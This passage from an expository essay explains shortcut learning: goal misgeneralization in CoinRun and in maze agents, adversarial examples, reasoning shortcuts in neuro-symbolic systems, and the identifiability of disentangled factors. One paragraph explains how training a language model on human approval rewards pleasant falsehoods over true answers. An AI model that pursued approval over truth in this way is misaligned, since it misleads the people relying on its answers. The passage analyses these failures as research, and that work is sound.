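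Langosco and colleagues found that the agent did much better when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. The two-weight model suggests why so few exceptions can help. Suppose 2% of its door-opening examples are lever handles. Only weights of 1 and 0 now fit every example. The model still picks up shine first, because using it reduces the error on most examples, but the lever handles keep producing an error until it has unlearned shine. Unlearning is slow. With the same step size, the initial error halves about every three steps, but the weights need about 1,900 steps to get halfway from 0.1 and 0.3 to 1 and 0. The CoinRun network is far more complicated, so the two-weight model explains only the direction of the effect, not its size.

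The exceptions also have to be of the right kind. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could later find coins anywhere in the level. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese near the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

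The coin, the end wall and the right-hand side appeared together in training, so it is harder to tell which of them the CoinRun agent had learned to pursue. Its network has two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images and found that they were much higher at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked with the character next to the wall, but in all 114 cases where the character reached the wall, the actor moved it straight through and kept it going right. The same rewards had led the critic to track the wall and the actor to track a direction, and neither tracked the coin.

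In another maze, the reward was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had made colour more important than shape. In a different game, agents earned rewards by opening chests with keys. Agents that had trained with too few keys still collected every key when there were twice as many keys as chests. Keys had always been useful during training, and an agent comes across them more often than it opens a chest, so collecting them may have been easier to learn.

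An agent that misses the intended goal may be pursuing a different one, or it may be incompetent. To tell which, Langosco and colleagues compare the probability of the agent's path if it were pursuing some goal with the probability if it were following a rule without a goal. In a small grid world, they calculated a 0.9999 probability that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, but only 0.07 for a path that got stuck. The method is impractical for large systems because it needs a list of possible goals and a prior for each. It also raises the question of priors again, because researchers can only identify goals that they have put on the list.

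Fine-tuning a language model creates a similar ambiguity between true answers and answers that people like, because the two coincide whenever the judges know the facts and care about them. Probes are small trained models, so they can take shortcuts too. The truth probes in Ying et al. (2026) and Poulis et al. (2026) learned from simple statements in which truth coincided with what people expect to hear, or with names that belong together. Some of these probes failed on statements where truth no longer coincided with those features.

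In CoinRun the reward was right, and the agent scored badly once the coin moved. When the reward is judges' approval, the reward itself is wrong if they sometimes prefer a pleasant falsehood. Suppose they choose the true answer in 95 of 100 comparisons. A model that always gives the true answer wins 95 times, and one that always gives the answer the judges prefer wins 100 times. The training data then fit approval better than truth, and further training of the same sort would only strengthen the preference for approval. A more varied set of questions won't correct this unless the judges get better at answering them.

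Varied training data can still help when the labels are reliable. This may be why Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on random games was less brittle than one trained on championship games. Strong players repeat familiar patterns, so the board and the recent moves are more closely correlated in their games.

### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Some shortcuts are invisible to people. Researchers can make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that it looks the same to us. One network labelled an altered picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Researchers call such pictures adversarial examples, and many used to think the pictures caused errors because of accidents of the training set.

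Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the network is often responding to something that really does predict the label. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns a picture *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. With two classes, where the label *y* is +1 or −1, a feature is useful if

average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0.

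A feature is robust if its average correlation with the correct label stays above zero even when an opponent makes the worst permitted small change to each picture. Ordinary training favors any feature that helps predict the label, whether or not it is robust, so a network will use a faint pattern of pixels as readily as a tail or a pair of ears.

To test this, the researchers took a picture of, for example, a dog and altered it slightly so that an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They labelled the altered picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog. They built a whole training set this way, trained a new network on it, and tested that network on unaltered photographs with correct labels. In one version, they chose each new label at random. In the other, the old label determined the new one, so every dog picture might be labelled "cat".

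| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10, small pictures of ten kinds of thing | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with new labels that depend on the old ones | 43.7% | 64.4% |

In the last row, a network that had learned what the pictures look like to people would have called ordinary dogs cats and scored below the 10% that guessing achieves on CIFAR-10. The trained network reached 43.7%, so it must have learned patterns that the alterations added and that also occur in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because our idea of which pictures are similar makes these patterns seem strange.

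This explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example, as its proponents acknowledge. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) applies a broader test than classifying photographs. If the invisible features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should also be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

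The features may also be less strange than they seem. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small parts that people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A slight change to the picture could then disturb the network's response to the nose without making the dog look different to us.

In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner (2020) thinks that whether it is a mistake to use such features depends on what they are and what we want them for. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that we prefer "green" to "grue" because evolution shaped us to notice similarities that helped our ancestors. That gives us some reason to trust our own sense of similarity, but it doesn't show that a network with a different one is wrong.

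Buckner argues that what a network detects could be an artifact, a product of the way a system processes its input, rather than noise or a real signal. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was, though there was no flare in the scene. When Buckner lived in Germany, he used to cycle through a forest where the flickering sunlight gave him migraines with a jagged blind spot. He had them nowhere else in the country, so the blind spot perfectly predicted that he was in that forest, though it wasn't a feature of the forest.

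A feature that people can't perceive may still be real. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and can see bright contrasts in plumage that looks dull to us. The same thing can also be an artifact for one purpose but not for another. For example, the director of a *Star Trek* film put hundreds of lens flares into it to suggest a bright future.

Buckner proposes three ways to make progress:

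- Researchers could classify the invisible features and find out which design choices produce each type.
- They could train very different kinds of network on the same data. A feature that turns up in all of them is less likely to be an artifact of one design.
- They could intervene on the feature. Treating a migraine doesn't change the forest, but if changing a pattern in a protein changed how the protein folds, the pattern would be more than an artifact.

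These tests would help show whether a feature is real, but a real feature can still be the wrong one. Shine is a real property of doorknobs, networks of many designs would detect it, and polishing a doorknob has real effects. A network that relies on shine still gets lever handles wrong. I think Buckner's appeal to purpose gives the right answer about the panda. People wanted a network that recognizes animals, so "gibbon" is an error even if the pattern in the altered pixels usually does occur with gibbons. In predicting how proteins fold, where nobody can see the answer in advance, relying on such obscure patterns could be an advantage.

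### Correct labels from the wrong concepts

Engineers sometimes try to prevent shortcuts by building rules into a system. In a neuro-symbolic system, a neural network takes a picture and produces outputs with names such as "red light", which engineers call concepts. Fixed logical rules then derive the label from these concepts. But the training data usually contain only the final labels, so nothing guarantees that the concept named "red light" responds to red lights.

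*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "reasoning shortcut" for cases where a system gives correct labels that obey the rules but gets the concepts wrong. In one example, the system sees two handwritten digits, each a 0 or a 1, and the label records only whether they differ. The network could read every 0 as "one" and every 1 as "zero" without affecting any label. If the label were the sum of the digits, the same swap would make some labels wrong.

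| Digits in the picture | Network's swapped reading | Do they differ? Correct label / label after the swap | Sum: correct label / label after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | no / no | 0 / 2 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | yes / yes | 1 / 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes / yes | 1 / 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | no / no | 2 / 0 |

When the label is "differ", the training set can contain every possible pair and still not rule out the swap. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), the label depended on whether the number of ones among four digits was odd. Every type of system tested gave accurate labels but read only 50% of the digits correctly. According to the paper, this suggests that the systems favored neither the intended reading nor the shortcut.

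Marconato and colleagues (2023) show how to count the shortcuts by listing every way the network could read the possible inputs and keeping those that give the correct label for every training example. One of these is the intended reading, and the others are shortcuts. If the network reads each digit separately and in the same way, there are four candidates: the correct reading, the swap, everything as "zero" and everything as "one". Both the correct reading and the swap fit the training data when the label is whether the digits differ, but only the correct reading fits when the label is their sum.

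A network that reads the two digits together can learn many more shortcuts. For example, it can read 0, 1 as "one, zero" while reading 0, 0 correctly. Counted the same way as before, there are 15 shortcuts when the label is "differ" and three when it is the sum. This helps explain the results of an experiment in which Marconato and colleagues trained systems of three designs to add two digits from 0 to 9, with every pair in the training data. They kept 30 runs of each design that predicted the labels almost perfectly. Depending on the design, between 82.9% and 100% of these runs had learned a shortcut. None had when the network was made to process each digit separately.

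*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) accordingly uses the addition task as an example without such shortcuts. A short proof shows this for a network that reads each digit separately and in the same way. The readings of two identical digits *d* must add up to 2*d*, and since the readings are the same, each must be *d*.

The proof holds only if those pairs are in the data. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) treats each training example as an equation. In one task, the readings of 0 and 6 had to add up to 6, those of 4 and 6 to 10, and those of 2 and 8 to 10. A network could satisfy these equations by reading 0 as 5, 6 as 1, 4 as 9, 2 as 7 and 8 as 3, and several training methods did produce wrong readings of this kind. An extra example such as 0 + 2 = 2 would expose the mistake, because the network would read the digits as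 5 and 7, which add up to 12. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) uses this approach on a similar task, adding example sums to the data one at a time to rule out wrong readings.

The consequences are more serious in driving. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The network could respond to pedestrians with its "red light" state, and the car would still stop every time. But if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive at pedestrians. Marconato and colleagues tested a system on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. When trained only on action labels, it scored 71.4 out of 100 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. Adding concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score slightly to 68.2.

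This is the disjunction problem in an engineered system. The "red light" state responds to both red lights and pedestrians, and the rule treats them the same way. On a theory like Millikan's, which looks at how later parts of a system use a state, its content may be something like *reason to stop*. If so, the state isn't wrong about pedestrians. Instead, the engineers misnamed it, and their mistake became dangerous only when they gave the state a new use.

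A network that swaps zeros and ones still has a state that responds reliably to each, so it seems to me to have learned the right concepts under the wrong names. Marconato and colleagues note in their 2025 overview that comparing the readings with a few correct examples and renaming them can repair a swap. Renaming can't repair a network that reads both a 5 and a 6 as "six", because its readings don't distinguish the two.

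When the data allow several readings, a system could at least express uncertainty among them. Given a 1 and a 0 in the "differ" task, it should assign a probability of 0.5 to the reading "one, zero" and 0.5 to "zero, one". Many systems can't do this because they assign probabilities to each digit independently. If each digit has a 0.5 chance of being a one, the reading "one, one" gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although it contradicts the label. A method called bears trains several networks, encourages them to find different shortcuts, and averages their readings. The networks agree on concepts that the data determine, so the average is uncertain only about the others. This captures some of the uncertainty that a single run of gradient descent misses.

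### When the data can identify the intended property

Data identify a property if no other property would fit them equally well, even if the amount of data were unlimited. Mathematicians have worked out when this is possible for networks designed to find the basic factors behind a collection of pictures, such as the size and brightness of an object. Ideally, the network would have what researchers call a disentangled representation, in which each factor has its own number that changes when, and only when, that factor changes.

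Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, prove that pictures alone can't guarantee that a model learns the factors that produced them. If two or more independent factors with a probability density produce the pictures, then infinitely many other sets of factors, each mixing all the original ones, would produce exactly the same distribution of pictures.

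Suppose that size *s* and brightness *b* vary independently and that each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Define

*u* = (*s* + *b*)/√2 and *v* = (*s* − *b*)/√2.

Then *u* and *v* are also independent and follow the same bell curves, and together they determine *s* and *b*. A world whose basic factors were *u* and *v* would therefore produce the same pictures as ours. A network that learns *u* and *v* misses nothing in the data, but its first number changes whenever either size or brightness does. The theorem extends this to factors that don't follow bell curves.

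Networks can still find the right factors despite this result, but their success depends on the assumptions built into them and on whether the world fits those assumptions. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the team found no reliable way to identify the good models without knowing the true factors.

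More varied data can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the variance of size rises to 4 in a second collection, while the variance of brightness stays at 1. Size and brightness are still independent, but *u* and *v* now have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5 and a correlation of 0.6. A network trained to find factors that are independent in both collections can therefore rule out *u* and *v*. If the pictures depend linearly on the factors, it can recover size and brightness, apart from their order, scale and sign. The training data must record which collection each picture came from. The variances must also change by different proportions, because *u* and *v* would have remained independent if both had risen to 4.

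An intervention is a deliberate change of this sort. An experimenter who alters only the size of objects changes the distribution of one true factor, but changes the distributions of both *u* and *v*. Training a network to find a description in which only one factor has changed therefore favors size and brightness over *u* and *v*. This works only if the experimenter changes one factor at a time. A photographer who enlarges an object by moving it closer to a lamp, for example, also changes its brightness.

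Labels can also rule out unintended readings. For neuro-symbolic systems, Marconato and colleagues prove that if the training data include every combination of concepts and a label for each concept, only the intended reading remains. In the two-digit example, a single labelled 0 would rule out the swap. They also prove that training on several tasks rules out every reading that fails at any one of them. In an experiment with only three pairs of digits, systems that learned to add them scored about 0 out of 100 on identifying the digits, and those that learned to multiply them scored between 37.6 and 78.1. Systems that had to do both scored at least 98.3.

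These proofs assume that each picture determines which concepts apply, that the concepts determine the label, and that the rules are correct. Newer work studies systems that learn the rules as well as the concepts, instead of getting the rules from engineers. According to the 2025 overview by Marconato and colleagues, Bortolotti and colleagues found that these systems can have vastly more shortcuts, because a wrong rule can make up for a wrong concept. At best, such systems can recover the right concepts under arbitrary names, with rules to match.

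Doorknobs may not meet even the first assumption. A brass knob glued to a wall as a decoration can look exactly like one that opens a door, so a photograph doesn't always show which it is. More photographs from more places won't enable a network to tell the two knobs apart, but a robot could find out by trying to turn the knob.
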